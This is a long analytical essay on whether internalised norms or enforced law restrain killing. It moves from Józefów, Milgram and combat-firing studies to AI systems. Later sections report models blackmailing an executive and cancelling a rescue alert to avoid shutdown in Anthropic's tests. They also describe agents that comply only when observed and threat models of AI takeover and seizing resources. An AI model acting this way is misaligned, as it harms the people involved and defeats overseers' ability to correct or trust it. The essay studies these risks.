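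Nazi propaganda gives some support to both theories. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) counted words about mental states in passages about Jews from 140 pieces published between 1927 and 1945. Words for feelings became rarer in the years before the mass murder began in July 1941, which fits Bandura's account. After the killing began, words for planning and intention became more common, as if the writers wanted readers to see a cunning enemy who deserved punishment. But only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and the gaps were worst in the earlier period.

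### Soldiers who did not fire

War is the most familiar case of licensed killing, but a famous statistic suggests that most soldiers refuse to kill. American Heritage reports that S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist and army historian, wrote after the Second World War that no more than a fifth of American infantrymen in combat, and often as few as 15 per cent, had ever fired at the enemy. He thought they had absorbed their civilisation's ban on killing so deeply that it stopped them without their being fully aware of it. Marshall was describing an internalised norm that held even when the state demanded killing and the enemy was shooting.

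Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and psychologist, made this figure central to his book *On Killing* (1995). Isegoria's blog post *Killology Research Group* (2005) quotes him using it as evidence that most people resist killing even when they face an aggressive enemy. According to Engen's *Killing for Their Country* (2023), the FBI Academy made *On Killing* required reading and West Point put it on its curriculum.

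Marshall probably made the number up. He said he had questioned 400 companies of about 125 men each, or about 50,000 soldiers, soon after they had fought. According to History News Network, the army historian Roger Spiller found no evidence of this and concluded that the systematic data "appears to have been an invention". Marshall's wartime aide couldn't remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired, and the question doesn't appear in his surviving notes.

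For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed an officer who had escorted Marshall to several of his group interviews in Korea. The officer remembered that firing came up only incidentally and that Marshall took few notes. Chambers concluded that the wartime figure was probably a guess.

The analyst Russell Glenn later collected real data, though from a different war. He writes on HistoryNet that he surveyed 258 veterans of an American division that fought in Vietnam. Only nine said they had never fired at the enemy. The veterans estimated that in a typical engagement about 84 per cent of the men with rifles and other individual weapons fired. When they explained why a comrade hadn't, 80 per cent mentioned fear. They also described men who worried about hitting their own side, had a jammed rifle, or were busy treating the wounded. Moral objections played only a small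 part.

Grossman believed that between the two wars, modern training had overcome a natural resistance to killing. Without Marshall's figure, there is no good evidence that firing rates were low before that training. Engen concludes that military history offers little support for an innate resistance to killing. But firing isn't the same as killing, since a soldier can shoot into the trees without aiming at anybody. He may also be defending himself, which most people's morality allows.

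One of Glenn's veterans remembered a medic in his platoon, a conscientious objector, who carried no weapon and said he would not fire one even if the enemy was overrunning them and his friends might die. The platoon respected him. His conviction didn't depend on what the army or his comrades expected, but he was unusual, and his job let him help them without killing.

### The offer at Józefów

Germany's Reserve Police Battalion 101 provides a harder test, because its victims were unarmed. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged dockers, drivers and clerks from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people from the Polish village of Józefów. In *One Day in Jozefow*, Browning (1991) reconstructed the day from interrogations by German prosecutors in the 1960s and early 1970s.

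Trapp had tears in his eyes. He said that the orders came from above and that he disliked them. He reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany, and some remembered him adding that the local Jews had helped the partisans. He had shifted responsibility to his superiors, made the killing seem less wrong by comparing it with the bombing, and given the men a reason to blame the victims.

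Trapp then said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to it could step out. One man did, and his captain shouted at him until Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve more followed, bringing the total to between 2 and 3 per cent of the battalion.

More men dropped out during the day. Some asked their sergeants for other duties, and several hung around the trucks trying to look busy. One shot an old woman and couldn't go on. Another asked to stop after he discovered that his second victim, a mother with her daughter, was a German from Kassel. In *Ordinary Men*, his 1992 book on the battalion (excerpted in 2024), Browning estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of the men became killers.

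Fear of legal punishment doesn't explain why the men shot. Trapp protected those who refused, and Browning writes that no defendant in hundreds of post-war trials could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians. A lieutenant who openly objected went home to Hamburg and got a promotion. Another man who refused got extra guard duty and no promotion, but his officers left him out of the firing squads because they thought he was "no man".

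Browning thinks the main pressure came from comrades. The battalion had orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, so a man who refused to shoot left his share of the killing to the others. He might also seem to judge them. Most refusers avoided this by saying they were too weak to kill, which left the battalion's norm intact.

These men had grown up before the Nazis came to power and learned the ordinary norm against murder. Bicchieri suggested that a newcomer to a murderous community would resist at first and then gradually give in. At Józefów most of the men gave in the same morning, although nearly all were horrified. Later killings were easier. One man said it was years before he began to think that what he had done was wrong.

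### Goldhagen's rival reading

The American political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same records and drew a different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that the men killed because they shared a violent hatred of Jews that was widespread in Germany, and because they thought the killing was right. He took Trapp's offer as evidence of their willingness, since men who could have declined chose to shoot. He attributed their distress at Józefów to the blood and shattered skulls rather than to moral doubt. He also pointed to men who later volunteered to search the forests, and to cruelty that nobody had ordered.

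Goldhagen was right to distrust what the killers told prosecutors, because a man who claimed to have shot reluctantly would look less guilty. His point about disgust is also plausible, since a person can feel action aversion while believing the act is right.

But a man may have had many reasons besides approval of the killing for not stepping forward, especially after watching a captain shout at the first one who did. Browning admits that the interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism and the policemen hardly mentioned it, so we can't tell from the records how much it mattered. He also found the battalion's surviving indoctrination pamphlets too dull, too late or too irrelevant to have turned these men into killers. But he thought years of propaganda had made it easier for them to exclude Jews from the obligations they ordinarily felt toward other people.

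If Browning is right, most of the men were somewhat reluctant to kill but wanted more strongly to stand by their comrades, whereas Goldhagen's reading implies that their moral convictions supported the killing. Goldhagen's reading is more troubling for anyone who hopes that inner morality will restrain people when norms fail, because moral convictions that don't depend on other people's rules can still favor killing certain people.

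### Milgram's volunteers

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tried to study obedience without hatred. In the early 1960s, he recruited volunteers at Yale for what they thought was research on memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to increase the voltage each time up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor who received no shocks, but in most versions he protested and demanded to be let out. Milgram's book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) gives the share of volunteers who continued to the maximum:

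| Version | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Assisted while somebody else gave the shocks | 93% |
| Heard the victim from another room | 63% |
| Sat in the same room as the victim | 40% |
| Had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Received the orders by telephone | about 21% |
| Received the orders from an apparent fellow volunteer | 20% |
| Saw two fellow "teachers" refuse | 10% |
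| Chose the voltage themselves | 3% |

Browning gives the figure for orders from a fellow volunteer as zero, but Milgram reported that 4 out of 20 obeyed.

The last row suggests that almost nobody wanted to hurt the man. Many did anyway when a scientist told them to, though fewer did as the victim came closer. Bandura thought people paid too little attention to this effect of closeness, since most volunteers refused once they could see the suffering and had to inflict it with their own hands. The example of others mattered even more. When two apparent colleagues walked out, nine in ten volunteers stopped too, so refusing can also depend on what other people do.

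Later researchers have questioned whether the volunteers believed they were hurting anyone. In Milgram's own follow-up survey, only 56 per cent said they had fully believed that the shocks were painful. Gina Perry and colleagues went through his archive and reported in 2020 that those who believed this were less likely to obey. Milgram's finding that about two-thirds of volunteers obeyed therefore probably exaggerates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger on request.

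The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's volunteers cooperated because they believed in the science, rather than out of obedience. Milgram himself thought that people in a hierarchy stop feeling responsible and become instruments of somebody else's will. The experimenter had four set phrases for volunteers who hesitated, and only the last, which told them they had no other choice, was a plain order. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2006, about as many people as in Milgram's day were prepared to continue past 150 volts, but everyone who heard the fourth phrase refused. On Haslam and Reicher's reading, the volunteers were more like Fiske and Rai's killers, who think they are doing something worthwhile, than like frightened subordinates.

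Milgram knew that the comparison with real killing has limits. The experimenter had assured the volunteers that the shocks would do no permanent damage, while the men at Józefów could see that they were killing people.

### Refusing openly and refusing in secret

In both the police battalion and Milgram's laboratory, being unobserved seems to have freed some people to avoid doing harm, the opposite of what the ring of Gyges is supposed to do. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, many volunteers gave weaker shocks than he had asked for. Policemen who had shot people in front of their comrades said that on patrol, when nobody keen enough to report them was around, they had let some Jews go.

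The policemen had a motive to invent such stories. Milgram's evidence is stronger because researchers recorded what the volunteers did, though the stakes were lower. It suggests that many people who harm others when told to still feel some private reluctance. This reluctance doesn't depend on sanctions, since in these cases any disapproval would have been for refusing.

Open refusal was rarer, and it took more than reluctance. The lieutenant who objected at Józefów had a prosperous family business to return to and didn't need a police career. He also said he already knew many Jews through his work. In 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw American soldiers massacring villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Bandura describes how Thompson landed between the soldiers and the surviving villagers and told his gunner to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He and other crews then flew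 about a dozen villagers to safety. Thompson and his crew also rescued a two-year-old boy from a ditch full of bodies. Thompson said he had a son of about the same age at home.

Both men saw the victims as people like those they knew, and that gave them a reason to refuse that no order could remove. Men like them show that some people have a restraint independent of the group's norms, but since 80 to 90 per cent killed, that restraint is often too weak to withstand the group. Most people want to do what those around them expect, which probably prevents a great many killings in peacetime but contributed to the battalion's killings. This evidence suggests that the man on the cliff path would be more likely to push his rival if colleagues were watching and expected him to do it than if he were alone with him in the fog.

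## Whether law could restrain artificial agents with different values

Enforcement can restrain people who don't care about their victims. Killings in Ceará fell soon after the patrols returned, though the gangs presumably hated each other as much as before. Some writers on AI think enforced rules could similarly protect people from artificial agents. If so, it would matter less whether anyone can give these agents a conscience.

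### Hanson's argument

The American economist Robin Hanson argued for this in 2009, after a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He thought they had missed the bigger picture. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who had to leave their country wouldn't choose a new one from a survey of its inhabitants' values. They would look for a place where they could sell their skills, buy things cheaply and live without much fear of theft or violence.
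2. They should judge immigrants in the same way. An immigrant's tastes matter a little, since he might crowd the hiking trails, but it matters far more that he is productive and obeys the law.
3. Robots about as capable as people would be like those immigrants. If they mostly get what they want by trading for it, people needn't care much what they want.
4. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills left to sell. They will be like someone choosing a country to retire in, who mainly needs the locals to respect his property.
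5. People could prosper for a long time in that world if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use with people.

Hanson concluded that a law both sides can accept matters more than agreement about values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he added that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between strangers, and that these depend much more on people's ability to make commitments and monitor each other than on empathy. He accepted that robots could be dangerous, but thought worrying about their values distracted people from more useful precautions.

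The first three steps fit ordinary experience, since most people buy food from companies whose values they know nothing about. The comparison with retirement is weaker, because in any country a pensioner would consider, nearly everyone already has some reluctance to kill him, and the police only have to deal with the exceptions. A country where only fear of the police protected him would be a much worse choice.

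Hanson's reply to Chalmers also makes a less comforting comparison, between people and the horses that cars replaced. People who liked working with horses could expect lower wages, but most horses could no longer earn their keep. Unlike horses, people own property, and Hanson thought modest savings could support many descendants if their property rights were secure. That makes the fifth step essential, but he said little about why powerful robots would keep to it.

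### Why values still matter

The AI researcher Katja Grace replied that Hanson was right about only one kind of shared value. If two people both love money, each wants it for himself, so sharing that value doesn't make them more peaceful. Researchers who want AI systems to share human values usually mean that the systems should want good things for people. Grace thought this would be far better than trade. She compared what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if the economy were run above all to please them. She also agreed that values would matter most if a single system took control of everything almost at once.

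But she expected rules to be more useful if AI improved gradually, because outsiders can check whether an agent follows them. An inspector can check whether a company gives its staff toilet breaks, but can hardly check whether its break policy is the best one by everybody's values. People would have the same trouble judging a system cleverer than they are, so they would have to trust whoever built it. A ban on killing is easier to check than concern for human welfare, although a clever system might disguise a murder as an accident, like the man on the cliff path.

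### The cost of weakening the law

Grace once assumed that law would protect people only while machines were about as clever as humans, but she later changed her mind somewhat. Her new account began with the idea that a powerful agent gains by taking someone's property if its value, minus the cost of taking it, is more than the owner would have produced with it.

Suppose a woman owns land worth 100 to a machine, and seizing it would cost the machine 10. The machine would gain 90 by seizing the land but only 60 by leaving her alone and trading with her, so it takes the land, and may kill her if she resists.

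Grace objected that this treats one machine and one person as if they were alone in the world. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever the strong try to rob the weak. The machine relies on that commitment too. Suppose the machine owns property worth 10,000, and getting away with robbing the woman raises the chance that others will later rob it of everything by 1 percentage point. The expected loss of 100 turns a gain of 90 into a loss of 10.

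| | Seize her land | Leave her alone while she can trade | Leave her alone once she can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the law | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Machine's own risk rises by 1 point | −10 | 60 | 0 |
| Machine's own risk rises by 0.1 points | 80 | 60 | 0 |

In the middle row she is safe even when she has nothing to sell, which supplies the reason missing from Hanson's fifth step. But she is safe only if robbing her sets a precedent that raises the machine's own risk by more than 0.3 points while she can trade, and by more than 0.9 points once she can't.

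Grace argued that an obvious line between the victims and everyone else would make the precedent less dangerous, because the robbers could expect the looting to stop there. The line between humans and machines would be very obvious. She therefore preferred a world with many kinds of machines and human-machine mixtures, and no separate laws for each group. Hanson similarly recommended that people and robots live among each other and use the same institutions.

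The calculation also changes if the machines rob all people at once. If people own 1 per cent of all property and the machines share it out, each machine gets only about 1 per cent richer, so even a small risk of becoming the next victim outweighs the gain. If people own half, each machine doubles its wealth. On this reasoning, the law would protect people best when they owned little. The dangerous time would be earlier, when machines were already strong and people still owned nearly everything.

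Even a large loss may not deter the robbers if others bear it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and used it to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, so the country lost trade, roughly as Grace's account predicts. The Inquisition carried on because it kept the property while the whole country bore the loss.

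### Whether anyone could enforce it

Grace accepted that an agent stronger than everyone else combined has no reason to fear the law. Hobbes's answer to the Foole, that nobody survives without allies, also fails for such an agent. If no agent was that strong, she thought safety depended on how many powerful agents there were and how easily they could unite. Anyone plotting to overturn the law has to win over a majority before somebody reports them.

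Suppose each agent that plotters approach has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance of keeping it secret is 98 per cent if they need two allies, 37 per cent if they need 100, and about one in 23,000 if they need 1,000. A world with a million powerful machines could therefore be safer than a world with three, because plotters would need more allies.

This arithmetic works only if the agents decide separately. Copies of one AI system might all respond to a proposal in the same way, so persuading one would mean persuading them all. Salib and Goldstein think that copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best described as one decision-maker. Copies might still come into conflict if each cared mainly about its own survival. But if they don't, a million copies may be no more restrained than one machine, and this seems to be the weakest point in Grace's argument.

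She was also unsure how much of the law's present stability comes from human compassion, which makes people reluctant to join in robbing a minority. A society that leaves its old people in peace may do so out of kindness, so we can learn little about machines from its example. Grace thought the treatment of hated minorities was a better test. She guessed that they usually fare much better with law than they would without it, though she hadn't looked into this extensively. The killings by the police battalion at Józefów are a counterexample, because the state that should have enforced the law against murder had ordered them.

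Enforcement can weaken even against an agent that could still be defeated. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between humans and AI systems that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side was equally likely to win. War is then worth 40 per cent of the original total to each side, so each would prefer any peace that gave it more. If the AI systems would instead win 95 per cent of the time and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, war would be worth about 94 per cent to them, and people could expect to keep at most 6 per cent in a peaceful settlement. That might still pay for a comfortable retirement in a very rich economy, but the share would fall to zero if the AI systems were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing.

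Salib and Goldstein suggest ensuring that an AI system would lose a lot by attacking. An off-switch could help even if it worked only some of the time. An emergency system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips could also help, because losing that production would probably harm an AI system more than it would harm people. These measures deter an attack without giving the attacker any reason to care about its victims.

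### Agents designed to obey

Another approach is to build agents that obey the law even when nobody could punish them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles should refuse to break important laws, even if their owners tell them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and break the law whenever they expect to get away with it.

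They compare the henchman to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares only about what the law will do to him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the alternative the internal point of view, in which a person treats a rule as a guide to how he should act. A henchman would use the ring of Gyges on its owner's behalf, but a law-following agent wouldn't, at least if it asked what a fair court that knew all the facts would decide, regardless of whether a real court was likely to find out.

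They worry most about governments. A would-be dictator currently needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse out of conscience or fear of prosecution. An AI henchman in the same job would only need to keep its boss out of trouble. If such agents replaced the soldiers, nobody would object as the lieutenant did at Józefów.

The proposal relies on something close to an internalised norm and shares its weakness. If a government legalised killing some group of people, an agent that cared only about legality would have no objection. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to core parts of constitutional and criminal law, which would help as long as the constitution still protected the victims.

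Existing law may also fit AI systems badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators didn't write existing laws with billions of AI agents in mind, and that many legal rules depend on human ideas such as intent. Even in a murder case, a court normally asks what the killer intended, and it isn't clear how to ask that about a system whose plan to dam a river happens to drown a village.

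Building such an agent is the harder problem. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, doubts that developers can make legal compliance last. Their success depends partly on whether trained systems have internalised norms at all. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their ideas without claiming a consensus. Waiting is a poor alternative. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt to superintelligence.

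### Agents with something to lose

O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without necessarily giving them rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats alone won't deter an agent whose designers have failed to make it want what people want. The law treats the agent as a company's property, and the agent already expects the company to delete or retrain it, so punishment can't make its prospects much worse. Grace's argument fails for a similar reason, because an agent that can't own anything doesn't have the 10,000 that her machine stood to lose.

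Salib and Goldstein describe humans and AI systems as being in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two prospectors. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

They think a legal right not to be deleted would be fragile. It would make AI systems better off only by making people worse off, so the systems would have good reason to expect people to take it back. They prefer giving AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and both sides would gain.

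In their model each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges peace has yielded more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. They leave out discounting, the lower value an agent puts on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. That is true only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, for example, the total never exceeds 3,000, however long trade continues. An AI system that saw an even chance of being shut down within a year would do better to attack if it traded once a day, but much better to keep the peace if it traded a thousand times a day.

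Trust is still necessary, because attacking remains the best response to an expected attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to an AI system, the system should refrain from attacking only if it thinks people are less than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, the system can tolerate a risk of attack of up to 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights while AI systems are still weak, because people would show that they intended to honour them by giving up some profit before they had to.

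Rights would also give AI systems something for courts to take away, so fines could deter them. *Against Coercion* (2026) would make an AI system the owner of its own weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that people could still shut down a system that has rights, provided they follow due process. But people can enforce a court's decision only while the system is too weak to resist, and wealth could make it stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight.

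This relies on deterrence and on peace being profitable, so people need to have something AI systems would want to buy. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if machines become better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even though she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system short of computing power might pay people to look after its servers.

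But if energy is the scarce resource, people use up what the system needs. Salib and Goldstein admit that the system would then have an incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Their agent spares people for the same reason that Gauthier's prospector spares his partner, and it has no more reason than the prospector to spare a sick old man with a bag of gold. Only Grace's argument protects the old man, and only if robbing him would make the robber less safe.

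## Whether an artificial agent would keep learned norms without sanctions

Courts, fines and off-switches restrain an artificial agent only while it has something to lose and people are able to take that away. An agent that could kill someone at no risk to itself would need an internal restraint. Developers train AI systems on huge amounts of human writing, much of which condemns murder, so we might reasonably hope that the systems also learn the norm against it.

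There is a fairly simple argument that an artificial agent with only learned norms would break them whenever it gained by doing so. People who refrain from killing when nobody would punish them rely on drives such as concern for the victim and aversion to the act. Training gives an artificial agent the content of human norms, so it can state them, apply them to new cases and predict who will object to a breach. But knowing a rule doesn't restrain someone who has no drive to keep it, as some psychopaths seem to illustrate.

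The claim about people is less settled than it sounds, because psychologists disagree about why people follow norms. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list explanations that range from ordinary reinforcement learning to adaptations that evolved specifically for norms. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the leading theory, that people inherit mental machinery specialised for rules, and proposes that much of the psychology behind following norms comes from culture. If she is right, a machine might be able to learn the motivation to follow rules as well as the rules themselves. But the learners in her account are human children, who dislike being scolded before they have been taught any norms.

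In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues simulated artificial agents, which don't have those feelings, learning by trial and error to gather berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the poison worked slowly, so the agents had trouble connecting the harm with its cause. In some versions of the simulation, that berry was taboo. Eating it left a visible mark, and other agents earned a reward for punishing anyone who had the mark. The taboo helped the agents learn to avoid the poison. They learned even faster when a second taboo covered a harmless berry, apparently because the extra rule gave them more practice at enforcement.

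These agents kept rules without sympathy or guilt, but only because they had been punished for breaking them. If the punishments stopped and the agents went on learning, they would eventually discover that the harmless berry was safe to eat. An agent whose training had ended might avoid it forever out of habit. To an agent that doesn't care about people, killing someone is like eating the harmless berry, because the only bad consequence is the punishment.

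### Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human social instincts, has a theory about what these agents lack. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) treats the brain as a learner that does more of whatever its reward signals favour. Pain produces a bad signal, and eating when hungry produces a good one. He thinks there are dozens of other reward signals, including one he calls Approval Reward.

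Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. You feel good if a colleague seems pleased with you and bad if she seems annoyed. The brain generalises to similar situations, including those where she isn't there and you imagine what she would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day, often when people are alone. He uses it to explain why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching, and why they shun people who break them.

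On the foggy cliff path, the man is alone with his rival, but he can still picture his friends' faces. Even if he were certain that they would never find out, the feeling this gives him wouldn't go away immediately. Byrnes compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider in it, which is unnerving even for someone who knows that the spider can't get out. Byrnes accepts that the effect may be small.

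Approval Reward would explain how a norm becomes internalised, but Byrnes attributes concern for the victim to a separate drive, Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward also supports whatever norm a person's friends and heroes hold. In Reserve Police Battalion 101, it would have pushed the men towards shooting. A machine with Approval Reward but no Sympathy Reward would be about as safe as the people whose approval rewarded it.

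The theory is still speculative, and the brain cells that Byrnes thinks produce these drives are hypothetical. Hu, who commented on his essay, thinks Byrnes overstates the role of approval. Byrnes had argued that saving for a car feels good mainly because the saver imagines other people being impressed. Hu replied that making progress towards a goal can feel good by itself, and that his own ageing parents took up exercise only partly to please him. If people can come to value things in several ways, a machine without Approval Reward might still come to value keeping a rule, but this would protect people only if it valued the rule against killing a great deal.

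### Rewarding a machine for being seen to obey

Byrnes thinks that rewarding a machine whenever it follows the rules, as a substitute for Approval Reward, would give it the wrong motive. He imagines someone secretly pressing a reward button each time a robot obeys, and predicts that the robot would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules".

Suppose a warehouse robot is supposed to slow down near people, but it maximises a score that takes no account of their safety. Slowing down loses it 3 points, and a supervisor adds 10 points each time she sees it slow down. The robot therefore gains 7 points by slowing down when she is watching and loses 3 when she isn't. If it can't tell whether she is watching, it does better to slow down as long as she watches more than 30 per cent of the time. If it can tell, it does best to slow down only when she is watching.

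*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a later essay by Byrnes, describes the same change in other rules. A system that searches for the best way to maximise its reward turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". If the rule against killing changed in this way, the system would be like the person Glaucon described, who is just only because he has to be.

Approval Reward works differently because it responds to what a person is thinking as well as to what others see. Suppose the robot also gets 4 points whenever it forms a plan that the supervisor would approve of. When she is away, slowing down still loses it 3 points, but it now gains 1 point overall. If slowing down lost it 5 points instead, the robot would speed up again as soon as she left. An internal reward of this kind restrains an agent only if it is larger than what the agent would gain by breaking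 the norm.

Byrnes's prediction depends on how the training goes. If the supervisor watches every training run, a robot that wants to slow down near people earns as many points as one that wants the supervisor to see it slow down, so the points can't determine which motive it learns. People who first obey a rule for praise can come to keep it for its own sake, like the woman who still brushes her teeth at forty. Byrnes thinks a machine would probably never learn to value the rule itself, and would quickly lose that motive if it did. His prediction seems most likely to hold for a machine that keeps learning and has many chances to break the rule unseen.

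### Imitators and reinforcement learners

Byrnes thinks that whether future AI systems would have anything like Approval Reward depends on how people build them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict human writing. Most of the people who produced that writing had Approval Reward, so the models behave to some extent as if they had it too. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes says he doesn't know who is right.

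Byrnes is much more confident about systems that get their abilities from reinforcement learning, which means trying things and repeating whatever earns a reward. These would have no Approval Reward unless programmers built it in, and nobody knows how to do that. Even an exact copy of the human drive might not work, because a machine doesn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, among other people. He estimates that about 99 per cent of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms, and he expects the figure to be zero for future systems as capable as people.

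In his 2026 essay he extends this to language models. He argues that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, so developers who want more will have to build systems that search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. He expects such systems to be ruthless by default, largely regardless of whether they started from a language model or from something new.

One reader objected that developers already train language models with more and more reinforcement learning, and that a model that began by imitating people might keep roughly human goals even as it got better at pursuing them. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. He thinks they would have to use results to decide which new ideas to keep, and that the influence of the original human writing would fade over the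 centuries.

The reader pointed out that people also judge ideas by their results, but social instincts keep most people from being ruthless, and suggested that a model might be able to imitate the whole process. Byrnes thinks models can imitate a man before and after he spends a month learning a new branch of mathematics, but not the way he changes during that month. They disagree mostly about what language models will be able to do. Even if Byrnes is right about the sealed world, his argument is little evidence about an agent with months of extra training rather than centuries.

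Another critic expected companies to avoid building frightening systems because customers don't want them. Byrnes replied that a dangerous system could be clever enough to seem harmless, that companies could make money from it in the meantime, and that researchers build impressive things even when they aren't profitable. His first point is the most relevant here, because a machine that has learned to look obedient would seem harmless to customers.

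Readers also doubted that adding Approval Reward would make a machine safe. One worried that a machine might tamper with its own approval signal or find ways to fool the people whose approval it was built to seek. Byrnes said he had "strong concerns" of this kind too, but no proof that the idea must fail. Another reader described changing whose approval they imagined, from a generic person to a fictional character of their own choosing. They began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of people they loved hardly affected them any more. This is one anonymous person's account, but a machine that could choose whose approval to imagine could escape its learned norms the same way.

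### What models say they would do

Current language models have clearly learned a good deal about human norms. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) tested six of them on cases in which somebody witnesses a crime. The crimes included assaults ranging from a shove in a hallway to a beating that broke bones, and the offender could be anyone from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. The researchers asked the models whether it was right to report the crime and whether people do report it. They also asked, "Do you report it in that situation?"

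On average, the models answered that reporting a crime was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but predicted that people would do it only about half the time. They predicted that people would protect friends and relatives, especially when the crime was minor. When asked what they would do themselves, the models chose reporting more than 90 per cent of the time. One model, o3-mini, answered that it would be right to report a best friend for burglary but that people wouldn't, because of loyalty.

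In Bicchieri's terms, the models had both normative and empirical expectations, and their own answers followed the normative ones. Bicchieri and Xiao found the opposite in people dividing money, who followed their empirical expectations when the two conflicted. The models' answers support the claim that training gives models the content of norms, and might seem to show that models would keep a norm even when they expected others to break it.

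But a model sacrifices nothing by saying yes, because it has no best friend to lose. The study also compared versions of another model, OLMo, and its results suggest that the training developers add after the first stage may encourage these high-minded answers. If so, the models may have learned what a good answer sounds like, which does not show that they would be willing to give something up.

### Blackmail and a cancelled alarm

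The American AI company Anthropic has tested models in situations where keeping a norm meant failing at their task. For its June 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment*, it put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. Newer models may behave differently.

In the best-known test, the model had instructions to promote American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. The researchers closed off the honest options by writing that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. The table shows how often some of the models tried to blackmail him.

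| Model | Blackmailed Kyle |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

Models often acknowledged in their written reasoning that an action was unethical, then took it anyway. Direct instructions against such actions often failed to stop them. They seem to have learned what the norm required without gaining enough motivation to follow it, as the argument from learned norms predicts. The researchers saw no misbehaviour of this kind when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, so harm was not a goal in itself.

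However, the rates vary too much to support the simplest version of the argument. All these models had learned from human writing that blackmail is wrong, and some almost never did it. Some may have failed to spot the opportunity, since Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose to 12 per cent after a small addition to its instructions. But the differences could also arise because some kinds of training make a norm more binding than others do.

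In another scenario, the executive who planned to shut the model down was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert had gone out to the emergency services, and the model could cancel it. According to Willison, a software developer who wrote about the report, most of the models cancelled it. He called the scenario particularly contrived, and FOX 5 NY's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* noted that nobody knew whether models would do the same outside a simulation.

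This case resembles Balzac's mandarin more than the cliff path, because the killer only has to send a command and never sees the victim. Action aversion wouldn't offer much protection even if the killer were human. The report also had no human comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many people would have cancelled the alert if given the same part in an obviously invented story.

### Removing the victim instead of the penalty

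A model that knows the story is invented has no reason to think that anyone will die, but it can still be penalized. A simulation therefore differs from the ring of Gyges, which lets its wearer harm real people without being punished. The penalty may even become more likely in a simulation, because people are most likely to read what a model did and retrain it when they are testing it.

| | Someone would be hurt | Nobody would be hurt |
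|---|---|---|
| Others may find out and impose a penalty | An ordinary crime | A test in a simulation |
| Nobody will ever find out | The ring of Gyges | A violent game played alone |

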